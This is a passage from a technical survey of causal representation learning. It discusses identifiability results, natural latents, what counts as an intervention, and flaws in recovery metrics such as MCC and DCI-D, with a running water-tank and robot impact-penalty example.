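Xi and Bloem-Reddy point out that the affine result does not need independence. One could model the valve and the level as jointly Gaussian, with five statistics (z₁, z₂, z₁², z₂² and z₁z₂) and therefore six labels. Each learned variable and its square would then both have to be quadratic in the true variables, so the learned variable would have to be linear in them. This would be a large improvement on allowing arbitrary smooth blends of valve and level, but every invertible linear blend would remain possible.

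### Fixing the latent distributions in advance

The iVAE learns the weights λ(u) together with the decoder. Xi and Bloem-Reddy prove that fixing enough of the latent distributions before training the decoder removes all ambiguity, including in the order and scale of the latent variables.

In an example with two independently operated valves and three folders, the modeller fixes the two latent variables as independent normals with standard deviation 1 in every folder, and with means (0, 0) in the first, (1, 0) in the second and (0, 1) in the third. An indeterminacy transformation A must now map each of these distributions to itself, rather than just to some allowed distribution. It must therefore preserve the ratio of the second density to the first, exp(z₁ − ½), so the first coordinate of A(z) is z₁. By the same argument, the third folder shows that the second coordinate is z₂, so A must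 be the identity. If the means were learned instead, the same folders would allow every rotation.

The general theorem needs K + 1 folders, where K is the total number of statistics. The folders' parameters must differ in enough directions, and the statistics must distinguish every latent state. The camera only has to be one-to-one.

This does not necessarily recover the valves. Suppose the true means are (0, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). These are the modeller's means rotated by about 53 degrees, so the frozen model fits perfectly, and its first coordinate is 0.6V₁ + 0.8V₂. Every laboratory that uses the same frozen means will obtain this blend instead of a valve. The data can refute a choice of means that gets the overlap between folders wrong, but the direction of the axes is a convention. If the true mean in the second folder were twice as far from the mean in the first, for example,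 no invertible map could make the frozen model fit, because such a map doesn't change how easily one can tell the two folders apart.

Xi and Bloem-Reddy suggest learning the distributions first, freezing them at some point in training and publishing them with the results. Other laboratories could then reproduce the codes, but the axes would still come from whatever solution the first training run reached. Xi and Bloem-Reddy acknowledge this, and they argue that talk of recovering "true" latent factors requires a philosophical position on whether such factors exist. If laboratories shared the same codes, an impact penalty would not vary with each laboratory's random seed, but all the robots could still be using a variable that misses the flood.

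### Symmetries that need not be causal

Many of the proofs so far rely on comparing observations that have something in common. *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (Yao, Rancati and colleagues, 2024) turns this approach into one theorem and derives 30 existing results as special cases. The theorem requires some of the encoder's coordinates to share a stated property across a known group of observations (invariance) and to keep all the information about the variables that really have that property (sufficiency). An encoder that meets both constraints recovers those variables as a block.

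In the simplest case, a second camera photographs only the water at the same moment. The water level is the same in both photographs, so if both encoders give a coordinate the same value, and that coordinate keeps all the information the photographs share, it must be a function of the level.

| Data | What stays the same |
|---|---|
| Two views of one moment | The value of every variable that both views show |
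| An intervention on one variable | The distribution of the variables that are not downstream of it |
| The same, using score functions | The score's coordinates, except those of the target and its parents |
| Two interventions on one variable | The target |
| A sequence in which actions change some variables | How the other variables depend on the previous moment |
| Several prediction tasks for one image | The variables that the tasks share |

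The iVAE is not in the table, because Yao and colleagues say that their framework does not directly include proofs based on auxiliary variables.

Much of the difficulty comes from a condition on the invariance itself, which must fail for any function that depends on a variable outside the block. In the tank example, the valve has the same distribution in the ordinary folder and the hose folder, but so does 4V₂ − V₁, which is normal with mean 0 and variance 65 in both. An autoencoder that enforced equal distributions and reconstructed every photograph could therefore return this blend in place of the valve. If the technician had drawn the hose levels around a different average, the blend's mean would have differed between the folders, which would have distinguished it from the valve.

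The same condition matters for a new result by Yao and colleagues, which shows that under nonparametric mixing, one soft intervention per variable is enough to recover each variable. This appears to conflict with Jin and Syrgkanis's converse and with the limescale example, in which V₂ − cV₁ fits as well as the level. The two results are compatible only if the condition excludes systems like the tank, and it's hard to see how a designer could check that from photographs.

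Yao and colleagues prove that a variable that none of the invariances cover is generally not identifiable, though it can be if it is independent of the recovered block and the encoder loses no information. So an experimenter has to arrange the comparisons so that each variable of interest stays constant, in some sense, in at least one of them.

The property also need not come from a real intervention. Yao and colleagues simulated a chain z₁ → z₂ → z₃ and replaced z₂ with fresh random values, while z₃ still depended on the old ones. In the tank example, this would be like editing the photographs to show a random water level without moving the gauge's needle. No physical action has this effect. An encoder trained to keep the distribution of two coordinates unchanged still recovered z₁ and z₃ fairly well as a block, with R² values of 0.86 and 0.87, and captured almost nothing of z₂ (0.07). The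 simulation is small and uses linear Gaussian mechanisms, but it supports the claim that distributional symmetry is what makes it possible to recover the variables. Learning the arrows between them often does require assumptions about real interventions.

A non-causal symmetry can help answer a causal question. Researchers used a classifier's output on videos of ants, some of them exposed to a chemical, to estimate the chemical's effect on grooming. They penalised the classifier when its error rates differed between experiments. In one set of tests, a moderate penalty reduced the bias of the estimated effect from about 100% of the true effect to 20%, but a much stronger penalty made the results worse again.

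### Variables that any other model must contain

When two cameras both show the water, its level is redundant because either photograph is enough to determine it. Suppose Alice and Bob have each learned a model of the same world. They agree on how to divide what they observe into two parts, X₁ and X₂, and on the probability of every observation, but their latent variables may be completely different. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) use redundancy to study when Alice can be sure that her latent variable Λ is a function of Bob's, and so is available in his model, whatever latent variable Bob uses.

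The answer involves two conditions:

mediation: P(x₁, x₂ | λ) = P(x₁ | λ) · P(x₂ | λ)
redundancy: Λ = g₁(X₁) = g₂(X₂) for some functions g₁ and g₂

Mediation means that Λ accounts for everything that links the two parts, and redundancy means that either part alone reveals Λ. A natural latent satisfies both conditions, at least approximately. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is an example, because one can measure it in any sizeable region and, given the temperature, two well-separated regions are nearly independent.

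Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Bob's latent variable satisfies mediation and Alice's is natural, then Alice's is a function of Bob's. In the exact version, Alice's latent equals both g₁(X₁) and g₂(X₂). Given Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so g₁(X₁) and g₂(X₂) are too. Since these are the same quantity, and a quantity independent of itself must be constant, Alice's latent is constant once Bob's is known, which makes it a function of Bob's.

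Without redundancy, Alice has no such guarantee. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent variable, since each trivially satisfies mediation. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's variable must therefore be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is what redundancy requires.

For the tank, let X₁ be a photograph of the valve and the water, and let X₂ be a photograph, taken in another room, of a gauge that shows the level exactly. The level is a natural latent for these two photographs, because either one reveals it and, once we know it, neither helps to predict the other. The valve is not a natural latent, because the gauge doesn't reveal it. Now suppose Bob's variables are the valve and the noise, (V₁, U₂), as in the model where a penalty on the second coordinate missed the flood. The theorem still applies, and the level is a function of Bob's variables, 2V₁ + U₂, but it is not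 one of his coordinates. The theorem guarantees that Bob's model contains the information, but someone would still have to find the function that extracts it.

A natural latent is also unique only in the information it carries. If two latent variables are both natural for the same X₁ and X₂, each determines the other, but the one-to-one function between them doesn't have to be smooth or increasing. If the water level is recorded in ten bands, a variable that numbers the bands in scrambled order is just as natural. If two cameras both showed the whole tank, the natural latent would be the complete state, which (V₁, V₂) and (V₁, U₂) describe equally well. Perfect interventions separate the coordinates of the state, whereas natural latents single out the level only if somebody chooses two parts of the world that share the level and nothing else.

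Often no such variable exists. If X₁ is the valve opening and X₂ the level, both measured directly, every combination of values is possible. A function of X₁ can then equal a function of X₂ only if both functions are constant, and a constant does not explain why the valve opening and the level are correlated.

Mediation alone is easier to build into a model. *Textual Belief States for World Models* (2026) describes text-based world models (learned simulators that an agent uses for planning) in which every prediction depends on the history only through a generated description of the current state. If the predictions are optimal, that description contains everything in the history that matters for them. It may also contain much else, because nothing requires the same description to be recoverable from a second source. Such a model is in Bob's position, and any natural latent linking past and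 future would be a function of its description.

The theorem also has an approximate form, with errors measured in bits. (A fair coin flip has an entropy, or uncertainty, of one bit.) The redundancy error ε_red is the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing just one of the two parts, and the mediation error ε_med measures how far X₁ and X₂ are from being independent given Bob's latent. Bob's latent then leaves at most

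ε_med + 2ε_red

bits of uncertainty about Alice's.

In an example from Wentworth and Lorell, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000, with every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely beforehand. Bob's latent is the bias, which satisfies mediation exactly because the two batches are independent once we know it. Alice's variable is the majority result of the first batch. The first batch determines this exactly, and the second leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits, nearly all of it from coins with a bias close to one half. So the bias determines the majority to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. The majority is redundant but not natural, because once we know the majority, the exact number of heads in the first batch still helps to predict the second.

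A bound like 0.12 bits applies to an average over everything that might happen, so it can hide rare events. Suppose Alice's variable records whether the room has flooded, which happens on one day in a hundred. The total uncertainty about flooding is only 0.08 bits, so the bound would hold even if Bob's variables had nothing to do with floods.

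## Whether an action counts as an intervention on a learned variable

Most of the guarantees for unpaired folders assume, for example, that the hose folder comes from a perfect intervention on the water level alone. This is a claim about a model, while the physical action was a technician disconnecting a pipe and picking up a hose. Li and colleagues write that changing one learned factor should correspond to changing one underlying causal factor, but someone still has to decide which physical actions change just one factor. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, argue that the standard formalism provides no rule for this decision, and that the most obvious rule makes causal models impossible to refute.

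Their framework distinguishes actions from interventions. An action is something somebody does in the world, and the framework records only the resulting distribution of observations. An intervention replaces mechanisms in a model. An interpretation specifies which actions count as which interventions. Under a given interpretation, a model is interventionally valid if it correctly predicts the distribution produced by every action that counts as an intervention.

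### Omar's three attempts

Jørgensen and colleagues introduce the problem with a dialogue. Omar has measured two quantities, A and B, which are jointly normal with mean zero. A has variance 1, B has variance 2, and their covariance is 1. He wants to know which causes the other. Sofia is sure that A causes B. She predicts that if Omar intervenes to set B to 5, A will keep its mean of 0 and variance of 1. Omar then tries three times to set B to 5.

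1. A has mean 2 and variance 4, and B has mean 0 and variance 7. Sofia points out that B is not 5.
2. A is always 1 and B is always 5. Sofia objects that Omar has also intervened on A.
3. A has mean 0 and variance 1, and B is always 5. Sofia declares that A causes B, as she predicted.

On the second attempt Omar did set B to 5, and the result contradicted the prediction. Sofia rejected the attempt because A changed, but the experiment was supposed to test whether A changes. Her rule accepts an attempt only if B is 5 and A keeps its old distribution, as predicted, so any attempt that passes will confirm the prediction, even if B causes A.

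Someone who believes that B causes A could use the same rule. Given Omar's data, their model gives A a normal distribution with mean B/2 and variance ½, so it predicts a mean of 2.5 for A when B is 5. They would dismiss the third attempt as an intervention on both quantities and ask Omar to keep trying until A had a mean of 2.5.

Philosophers have long known of this circle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an intervention as a "surgical" change, one that can affect the outcome only through the variable it targets. Giving patients a useless drug is not surgical if the act of treatment helps them through a placebo effect. One must therefore already know something about the causes at work to recognise a surgical change. According to the entry, an account of this kind cannot reduce causal claims to non-causal ones but can still be illuminating.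 It may be enough for a philosopher who wants to know what causal claims mean, but it does not settle whether Omar's third attempt tested anything.

### Four requirements that lead back to the circle

Sofia's rule is hard to avoid. Jørgensen and colleagues list four requirements that one might reasonably place on an interpretation:

1. If an action produces exactly the distribution that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
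2. An action does not count as two interventions for which the model predicts different distributions.
3. Whether an action counts as an intervention does not depend on which other interventions are under consideration.
4. An action that creates dependencies which the graph rules out does not count as an intervention.

They prove that every interpretation meeting all four requirements agrees with Sofia's rule, at least for actions that change the distribution of the variables. Suppose an action counts as an intervention d. By the fourth requirement, the resulting distribution fits the graph, so some intervention b, perhaps on every variable at once, reproduces it. Now suppose b is added to the interventions being considered. The action counts as b because it produces b's distribution, and it still counts as d because adding b should not change whether it does. The second requirement then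 implies that b and d have the same distribution, so the model's prediction for d was correct, and an action that contradicted that prediction could not have counted as d.

Under this reading, every model that fits the observational distribution is interventionally valid. In the tank, a model in which the level causes the valve opening fits the ordinary photographs if the opening has mean 0.4V₂ and variance 0.2. The new valve schedule changes both of that model's mechanisms, so its supporter would say the technicians intervened on both variables, and no folder of photographs could disprove this. The identifiability theorems exclude this model only because they assume single-node interventions.

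### Ways out of the circle

To make refutation possible, an interpretation has to drop at least one of the four requirements. Jørgensen and colleagues work through several choices.

| Reading | An action counts as an intervention if | Requirement given up | What can refute a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | The result matches the prediction | None | Nothing |
| Perfect | It makes the targets independent of their causes, and all other variables still depend on theirs (or, if they have none, keep their distribution) | 1 | An action that is perfect for some variables and soft for others |
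| Single-node | It gives the targets the stated new mechanisms, whatever else it changes | 2 | An action that changes several mechanisms |
| Simplest action | It qualifies under the single-node reading, and no simpler action does | 1 and 2 | Depends on the measure of simplicity |
| Ranked list | The result matches or, if nothing matches, the intervention ranks first among the single-node candidates | 3 | An action that matches no intervention under consideration |
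| New dependencies allowed | Each mechanism, taken separately, is as the intervention states | 4 | An action that creates a dependency the graph rules out |

The ranked list mainly shows that the third requirement does not follow from the others. Allowing new dependencies helps only if the graph lacks an arrow between some pair of variables. The tank's graph connects its only two variables, so no action could refute it under that reading.

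The perfect reading also has a drawback for the tank, because the month of limescale would not count as an intervention at all, and a model could make no testable prediction about it. But the reading does allow experiments to refute some models. Suppose low-density cholesterol (LDL) and high-density cholesterol (HDL) are independent standard normal variables, and a heart disease score has mean 2·LDL − HDL. A researcher who measures only total cholesterol finds that the score rises by half a unit for each unit of the total, and concludes that total cholesterol causes heart disease. An action that raises LDL by one unit also raises the total by one, but it raises the score by 2. This refutes the researcher's model under the perfect reading, which counts the action as an intervention on total cholesterol. It would not refute the model under the circular reading, which would count the action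 as an intervention on both total cholesterol and heart disease.

The single-node reading is stricter, since any available action that changes two mechanisms can refute the model. It can also support the opposite arrow. In one example with two binary variables, Z₁ is a fair coin and Z₂ agrees with it 60% of the time. Of the four available actions, one fixes Z₂ at 1 and makes Z₁ equal 1 with probability 0.6, and another fixes Z₂ at 0 and makes Z₁ equal 1 with probability 0.4. The other two fix Z₁ at 1 or 0 and make Z₂ a fair coin. A model with the arrow Z₁ → Z₂ can reproduce all four results, but only by changing both mechanisms each time. With the arrow reversed, every action is a perfect intervention on one variable. The single-node reading therefore rules out Z₁ → Z₂ and allows Z₂ → Z₁. Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge that they fine-tuned these actions, and an experimenter would be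 unlikely to encounter them by chance.

Requiring the simplest action is meant to be less strict, but it needs a definition of "simple". Suppose a person chooses among six positions, with 1 to 3 on the left and 4 to 6 on the right. Odd positions give a reward of +1 and even ones give −1, so a model that records only the side predicts that going left gives +1 two times out of three. This prediction is right if specific choices count as complex, because the simplest way to go left is then to pick one of the three left positions at random. If complexity means the number of steps, the simplest way is to walk to position 2, which is nearest and always gives −1, so the prediction is wrong.

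### No unique causal representation

Jørgensen and colleagues define a representation as causal if it has an interventionally valid model, given an interpretation and a set of interventions. Under the circular reading, a representation is causal whenever some model fits its observational distribution. Under the other readings, whether it is causal depends on the reading and on which actions are available.

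The definition partly supports the usual target of identifiability. If every available action changes a single mechanism, the model with the true variables is valid under the single-node reading. So is every model that differs from it only by reordering the variables and applying a function to each one separately. Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that calling one of these models the "ground truth" is arbitrary. But models outside this class can also be valid, including some that discard information.

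Suppose two valves feed one tank and affect the level equally, and people sometimes turn one valve and sometimes both. Under the single-node reading, turning both also counts as an intervention on the first valve alone. A model with separate valves predicts the wrong level for that intervention, so it is not valid. A model with only the combined opening and the level is valid, because the level responds to the sum in the same way however people produce it. Total cholesterol is also a sum, but its two parts affect heart disease differently, so a model in which total cholesterol causes heart disease is not valid under this reading. Reversing the arrow does not give a valid model either.

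A representation that assigns zero to every image is trivially valid, so designers need further criteria, for example that the representation loses little information or that someone can actually carry out each modelled intervention. Jørgensen and colleagues regard the choice among such criteria as neglected. For an impact measure, one criterion would have to be that the water level appears somewhere in the representation, because the definition of a causal representation does not require it.

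### Protocols and sparse changes

Theorists can reply that scientists rarely argue like Omar and Sofia. A laboratory protocol specifies what the technician may touch, and everyone who knows how a hose works will agree that it acts on the level. Jørgensen and colleagues accept that successful science often relies on such unstated restrictions, but they doubt that the same agreement exists for variables an algorithm has learned, especially when a language model proposes the experiments and a human carries them out.

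Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022), in *Phenomenological Causality*, call one version of the protocol reply "hardware analysis", in which an investigator checks whether a knob on an electrical device acts on only one voltage by opening the device and tracing the wires. This works well for the tank, whose pipes anyone can inspect. But Janzing and Garrido Mejia point out that tracing the link from knob to voltage is the same kind of task as tracing the links between voltages, so it may be no easier. The method also can't be applied to a variable like gross national product, which has no wires to trace.

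One answer relies on sparsity and does not require inspecting the hardware. von Kügelgen and colleagues motivate their assumption about the folders with the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, that changes in distribution tend to affect only a few mechanisms. Janzing and Garrido Mejia turn this hypothesis into a definition. Given a set of elementary actions, they call a graph causal if each action changes at most one mechanism.

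In one example, a child places a ball on a sloping track, and two light barriers measure its speed at the bottom. An older child tends to choose higher starting positions, which does not change how speed depends on position. Moving the barriers changes that dependence without affecting the starting positions. Changing the distribution of speeds without changing how position depends on speed would require changing both the starting positions and the barriers, with the two changes tuned to each other. The simple actions therefore favour the arrow from position to speed.

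This avoids the circularity because it starts from the actions, but it also makes the causal arrows depend on those actions, a consequence that Janzing and Garrido Mejia accept. Suppose X₁ causes Y₁ and Y₂ causes X₂, but people discuss only the average of the two X's and the average of the two Y's. Someone who acts on X₁ and Y₁ will conclude that the X average causes the Y average, while someone who acts on X₂ and Y₂ will conclude the reverse.

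### A robot that turns the valve and tips a bucket

Suppose the designers have learned a perfect model of the tank from the three original folders, with the right variables and the right arrow. The robot then finds its own routine, in which it opens the valve by one unit and, in the same movement, tips a bucket of water into the tank. The model predicts that the level will rise by 2, but the bucket adds another 3, so the level rises by 5 on average.

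Under the circular reading, the routine is an intervention on both variables and the model is not wrong. However, the designers can classify the routine this way only after seeing its result, so they can't use the model to predict that result. Under the perfect and single-node readings, the routine counts as an intervention on the valve, and its result refutes a model whose variables and arrow are correct. Jørgensen and colleagues construct a case of the same form, in which the training environments meet the conditions for linear identifiability and a third, unseen action shifts both variables. They conclude that validity requires assumptions about all possible actions, not only those in the training data.

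Requiring an intervention to be the simplest action does not settle whether the routine counts as one. If the robot can also turn only the handle, with less effort, then the routine is not a valve intervention, and the model is not refuted but does not cover the routine. If the robot triggers the whole routine with one command, while a new valve schedule takes technicians a month, the routine may be the simpler action.

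The encoder still infers the level correctly from the photograph taken afterwards, so a penalty on the observed rise in the level would be 5λ. But a robot that treats its routine as a valve intervention when planning will wrongly predict a penalty of 2λ and may go ahead.

A protocol can settle what the technicians did in the three folders, but it says nothing about a routine that nobody anticipated. Sparsity can even point the wrong way. Define

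W₁ = (U₁ + 3U₂)/√10
W₂ = (3U₁ − U₂)/√10

which, like U₁ and U₂, are independent and standard normal. The routine adds 1 to U₁ and 3 to U₂, so W₁ rises by about 3.16 and W₂ does not change. In these variables the routine is a perfect intervention on W₁. The new valve schedule and the hose each change two mechanisms here (if the graph allows an arrow from W₁ to W₂), compared with one each in terms of valve and level. But if the designers add three folders in which the robot performs different amounts of its routine, the valve and level need eight changes of mechanism in total, and W₁ and W₂ need only seven. Choosing the sparser of these two descriptions would then select W₁ and W₂, and a penalty on W₂ would be zero while the tank overflowed.

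Pearl (2019), in *On the Interpretation of do(x)*, would keep the original model. He treats an intervention as an ideal action without side effects, which may not be feasible today, and attributes any impact beyond the model's prediction largely to side effects of the real action. That is right here, because the valve accounts for 2 units and the bucket for 3. Without independent support for the model, though, this explanation would repeat Sofia's move. An impact measure is also supposed to include the bucket's 3 units.

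Pearl offers a way to get such support through indirect tests. If an action affects an outcome only through some intermediate variable in a model, one can sometimes calculate the action's effect from observational data and compare it with the result of a randomized trial of the action. Designers could apply the same idea by making the robot's command a variable in the model, since there is no dispute about whether the robot issued it. If the command affected the level only through the valve, the level would rise by 2, but a trial would show a rise of 5.

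Janzing and Garrido Mejia consider the extreme form of this approach, in which only the knobs can be intervened on. They find it clean but object that it abandons any causal understanding of what happens inside the box. For a robot, this loss has practical consequences. As Pearl notes, a reinforcement learner that only tries actions learns only the effects of those actions, so predicting the effects of an untried command requires a causal model. That model must assume which mechanisms the new command will change, and the three folders contain no evidence about that.

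## How recovery is measured and how trained models fare

Even if each of the designers' folders comes from an intervention on a single variable, the theorems describe only models that fit the data exactly, whereas a trained network fits a finite number of photographs approximately. Researchers test how much this matters by running their methods on data whose true variables they know and comparing the learned variables with the true ones.

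### Comparing learned variables with true ones

The usual score is the mean correlation coefficient, or MCC. One computes the correlation between every true variable and every learned one, ignores the signs, pairs the variables so that the total is as large as possible, and takes the average:

MCC = (1/n) · max over π of Σ |corr(V_i, Z_π(i))|

In ordinary operation, the tank's valve has variance 1, its level has variance 5, and their correlation is 2/√5, or 0.89. Suppose a model has learned the valve V₁ and the noise U₂. The learned valve has a correlation of 1 with the true valve and 0.89 with the level. The noise has a correlation of 0 with the valve and 0.45 with the level. Pairing valve with valve and noise with level gives an average of (1 + 0.45)/2 = 0.72, and the opposite pairing gives (0.89 + 0)/2 = 0.45. The MCC is the higher of the two averages, 0.72.

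Reordering the learned variables, flipping their signs or changing their units does not affect this score, but applying a nonlinear function does. If a model learned the cube of a standard normal variable, its correlation with the original variable would be only 0.77, although the theorems for a general smooth camera allow this transformation. An MCC based on rank (Spearman) correlation would give 1, because a smooth invertible function on a line always rises or always falls.

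Another common score, R², is the share of each true variable's variance that a regression on all the learned variables explains. With linear regression, R² is 1 whenever the learned variables are an invertible linear mixture of the true ones, so it can show that the learned variables contain the information in the true variables, but not that they separate one true variable from another.

DCI-D, the disentanglement part of a three-part score called DCI, is meant to test separation. One trains a predictor for each true variable and records how important each learned coordinate is to it. If p_j is the share of a coordinate's importance that goes to predicting V_j, the coordinate scores

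D = 1 − (entropy of p) / log n

which is 1 if the coordinate helps to predict just one variable and 0 if it helps equally with all of them. The total is an average weighted by importance. Order and scale do not affect it, and with a flexible predictor neither do elementwise functions.

For the tank, with the absolute coefficients of a linear regression on standardised variables as importances, the scores are:

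| Learned variables | MCC | R² | DCI-D | Hose water that counts the same as opening the valve by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V₁ and V₂, in any order and units | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| V₁ and U₂ | 0.72 | 1 | 0.19 | 0 |
| V₁ and V₂ + V₁ | 0.995 | 1 | 0.55 | 3 |
| V₁ and V₂ + 98V₁ | 0.95 | 1 | 0.92 | 100 |

None of the scores tracks the last column, which shows what a penalty on the second learned variable would do. In the last row, the learned "level" is almost entirely valve, yet all three scores are above 0.9. The MCC is high because valve and level are correlated, so either one predicts the other well. DCI-D is high because the regression recovers the level by subtracting two large, nearly equal quantities, which makes both coordinates seem to matter only for the level.

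### Settings in which the scores fail

Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, examined such failures systematically. They reviewed 62 papers on causal representation learning and nonlinear ICA from 2020 to 2025. Of these, 25 used the MCC, 9 used R² and 2 used DCI. They then built encoders by formula instead of training them, so that any wrong score would be caused by the metric and not by the optimiser.

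| Setting | MCC | R² | DCI-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear blends of correlated variables | As high as 0.97 | Unaffected by the correlation | Close to 0 |
| Nine of ten independent variables missing | 1 | About 0.1 | Tends to 1 in theory |
| Many more coordinates than variables | Falls from 0.85 to 0.65 if each variable is spread over several coordinates | Collapses for some nonlinear codes | Rises from 0.42 to 0.80 for linear blends |
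| Random numbers, half as many coordinates as samples | 0.83 | About 0 | Somewhat raised |

The effect of correlation follows from a short formula. Take three variables of variance 1, where V₂ and V₃ have correlation ρ and V₁ is uncorrelated with both. The encoder returns V₁ unchanged, together with V₂ + εV₃ and εV₂ + V₃. For ε between 0 and 1,

MCC = ⅓ · [1 + 2(1 + ερ) / √(1 + ε² + 2ερ)]

With ε = 0.5, the score is 0.93 for uncorrelated variables and 0.99 for ρ = 0.9, although the encoder is the same. An encoder that returns V₂ + V₃ twice has lost a variable, yet it still scores 0.98 when ρ = 0.9. Causal variables are usually correlated, so this problem is common in causal representation learning.

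The MCC does not detect missing variables because it averages only over matched pairs. Joshi and colleagues prove that DCI-D has a similar problem, since a variable that no coordinate predicts has no weight in the average, though they also report a simulation in which DCI-D declined as variables went missing. R² does fall when a variable is lost, and it stays near 1, as it should, if the missing variable is a function of a single variable that the encoder kept. But if the missing variable depends jointly on two others, as voltage does on current and resistance, none of the scores shows that the information is still there.

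Random numbers can score well because the matching step picks the largest of many chance correlations. With m coordinates and n samples, the expected score is at least about √(2 log m / n). Joshi and colleagues conclude that the MCC is unreliable when m/n exceeds 0.1. That rule suits small samples, but the formula depends mainly on n. With 4,096 coordinates and 8,192 samples, m/n is 0.5, yet the formula gives only 0.05. Their other suggestion, reporting the score of a random encoder of the same size alongside the real one, is safer.

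They consider all three scores reliable if the true variables are independent and the encoder has the right number of coordinates. They recommend R² for correlated variables, and several scores together for encoders with extra coordinates. R² does not help with the tank, because it is 1 in every row of the first table. In a simulation, one can check more directly by holding the true level fixed, moving the valve, and seeing whether the learned level changes.

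### Results on simulated data

In 2023, von Kügelgen and colleagues tested their two-variable theorem on 50 simulated systems. In each system, V₂ := αV₁ + U₂ with |α| between 2 and 10, and a random three-layer network turned V₁ and V₂ into two observed numbers. The data came from three environments with 200,000 samples each. One environment had no intervention, and the other two each had a perfect intervention on a different variable, which shifted that variable's mean to 2 or −2.

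Four kinds of model were trained on each system, one for each combination of a right or wrong graph and a right or wrong assignment of interventions to variables. All were normalizing flows, which are invertible networks that can compute the exact probability of each data point. Only the models with both the correct graph and the correct assignment reached an MCC close to one. They also had the highest likelihood on held-out data in most of the 50 systems, so likelihood is a useful but fallible guide to the right model.

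In ordinary data, the two variables in these systems have an absolute correlation of at least 0.89, so an MCC close to one would not by itself rule out learned variables that mix the two. Comparison with the misspecified models is better evidence, because they scored lower on data with the same correlation. A harder test used three variables, nonlinear mechanisms and one intervention per variable instead of the two that the theorem requires. The correct assignment still usually had the highest likelihood, but by a smaller margin.

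In early experiments on images, Ahuja and colleagues also found that the MCC rose as they used more interventions per variable, consistent with their theorem.

These experiments had no measurement noise, or very little. Wu, von Kügelgen and Blei (2026), in *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations*, study noisy measurements, but they assume a linear camera and give the algorithm the graph and the intervention targets. Suppose y is a noisy reading of a variable, the noise is Gaussian with variance σ², and f is the density of such readings in one environment. The best estimate of the true value is then

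y + σ² · (gradient of log f at y)

so the correction moves an unusual reading towards values that are more common. The algorithm alternates between estimating this gradient, correcting the latent values and updating the camera.

In 40 simulations with a chain of four variables, 100 observed quantities and 2,000 samples per environment, this method recovered the variables more accurately than methods without the correction. It was less accurate when it ignored which environment each sample came from. Wu and colleagues then used real measurements of 11 proteins in human immune cells as the latent variables and simulated only the observations generated from them. The correction roughly halved the median error compared with principal component analysis, a standard method that uses no causal information. But the version that ignored the environments did about as well as the others. This may be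 because the known interventions covered only six of the 11 proteins, but most of the improvement on the protein data seems to have come from removing noise rather than from causal information.

### An optical apparatus with known causes

*Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) uses a real camera, whereas a simulated camera is a formula chosen by the simulation's author. The apparatus is a tunnel with a coloured light source at one end, two rotating polarising filters, several sensors and a camera. The five causes are the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two filters. A computer sets all five, so the experimenters can choose any causal structure and know the right answer. Because the causes are set this way, the experiment tests assumptions about the camera but not about natural causes.

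They tested one method from each of three families, with these results:

| Method | Score | Real data | Simulated images and readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, one intervention per variable | MCC (ideal 1) | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Contrastive, one intervention per variable | Wrong arrows (ideal 0) | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| CITRIS, sequences with known interventions | R² with the matching cause (ideal 1) | 0.09 | 0.12 |
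| CITRIS, sequences with known interventions | Largest R² with another cause (ideal 0) | 0.62 | 0.64 |

The contrastive method is the classifier that Buchholz and colleagues derived from their theorem. Gamella and colleagues gave it 60,000 images whose causes followed a linear Gaussian model, as the theorem requires. On real images it failed to recover the causes, and five random initialisations produced very different graphs. It did much better when a small neural network generated the images from the same settings without noise, although the two kinds of image look much alike.

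Noise is the likely cause. The theorem's proof can accommodate noise that is added to the image, but the implementation assumes there is none. In the tunnel, the light source flickers 2,000 times a second, and the strength of the noise depends on the filter angles. Gamella and colleagues suggest that the method may lack the statistical power to detect interventions under such noise.

CITRIS did badly on both kinds of data, so the real camera cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers who tested it could not determine why, but suspect that a failure in one of its interacting parts disrupts the others. They also left out a step that the original work used to select models, because that step requires knowing the true causes.

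The third method compares several views of the same moment. It recovered the three colours from the camera and a set of light sensors, even though different colour settings can produce similar sensor readings, which violates the method's assumptions. But it failed to recover the filter angles from the camera and a sensor that reads the angle almost directly. The brightness of the image depends on the difference between the two angles, and only a faint halo of reflections at the edge reveals each angle separately. Because of the halo, each pair of angles produces a different image, as the theory requires, but a network can easily miss the halo.

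A network of the same design did find the angles when the experimenters trained it on the correct values. Designers who can label even some photographs with the true water level may therefore do better using those labels than relying on an identifiability theorem.

Gamella and colleagues checked their code on the methods' original test data, tried many training settings and consulted some of the methods' developers. They acknowledge that other architectures or more data might have helped the second and third methods. They argue that a general-purpose method should work on a system as simple as the tunnel, although success there would not guarantee success elsewhere.

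### How much data recovery takes

Poor results could simply mean too little data. Acartürk, Varıcı and colleagues (2024), in *Sample Complexity of Interventional Causal Representation Learning*, proved the first bounds on how much is enough. They assume a linear camera without noise and one soft intervention per variable, and allow any smooth mechanisms. To recover the variables with a mean squared error of at most ε², apart from mixing with their parents, and with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have a number of samples of order

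((1/ε) · log(1/δ))⁴

Halving the error ε then takes up to 16 times as many samples, and reducing it tenfold takes up to 10,000 times as many. Recovering which variables are ancestors of which takes a number of samples of order (log(1/δ))⁴. This number doesn't depend on ε because a graph is either right or wrong. The constants in these bounds depend on the system, so the bounds don't give the number of photographs needed for the tank.

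The proof uses estimated score functions, whose differences between environments are never exactly zero, so Acartürk and colleagues replace each test for zero with a threshold. For example, they count the directions in which the score differences vary by more than some small amount and treat the others as noise.

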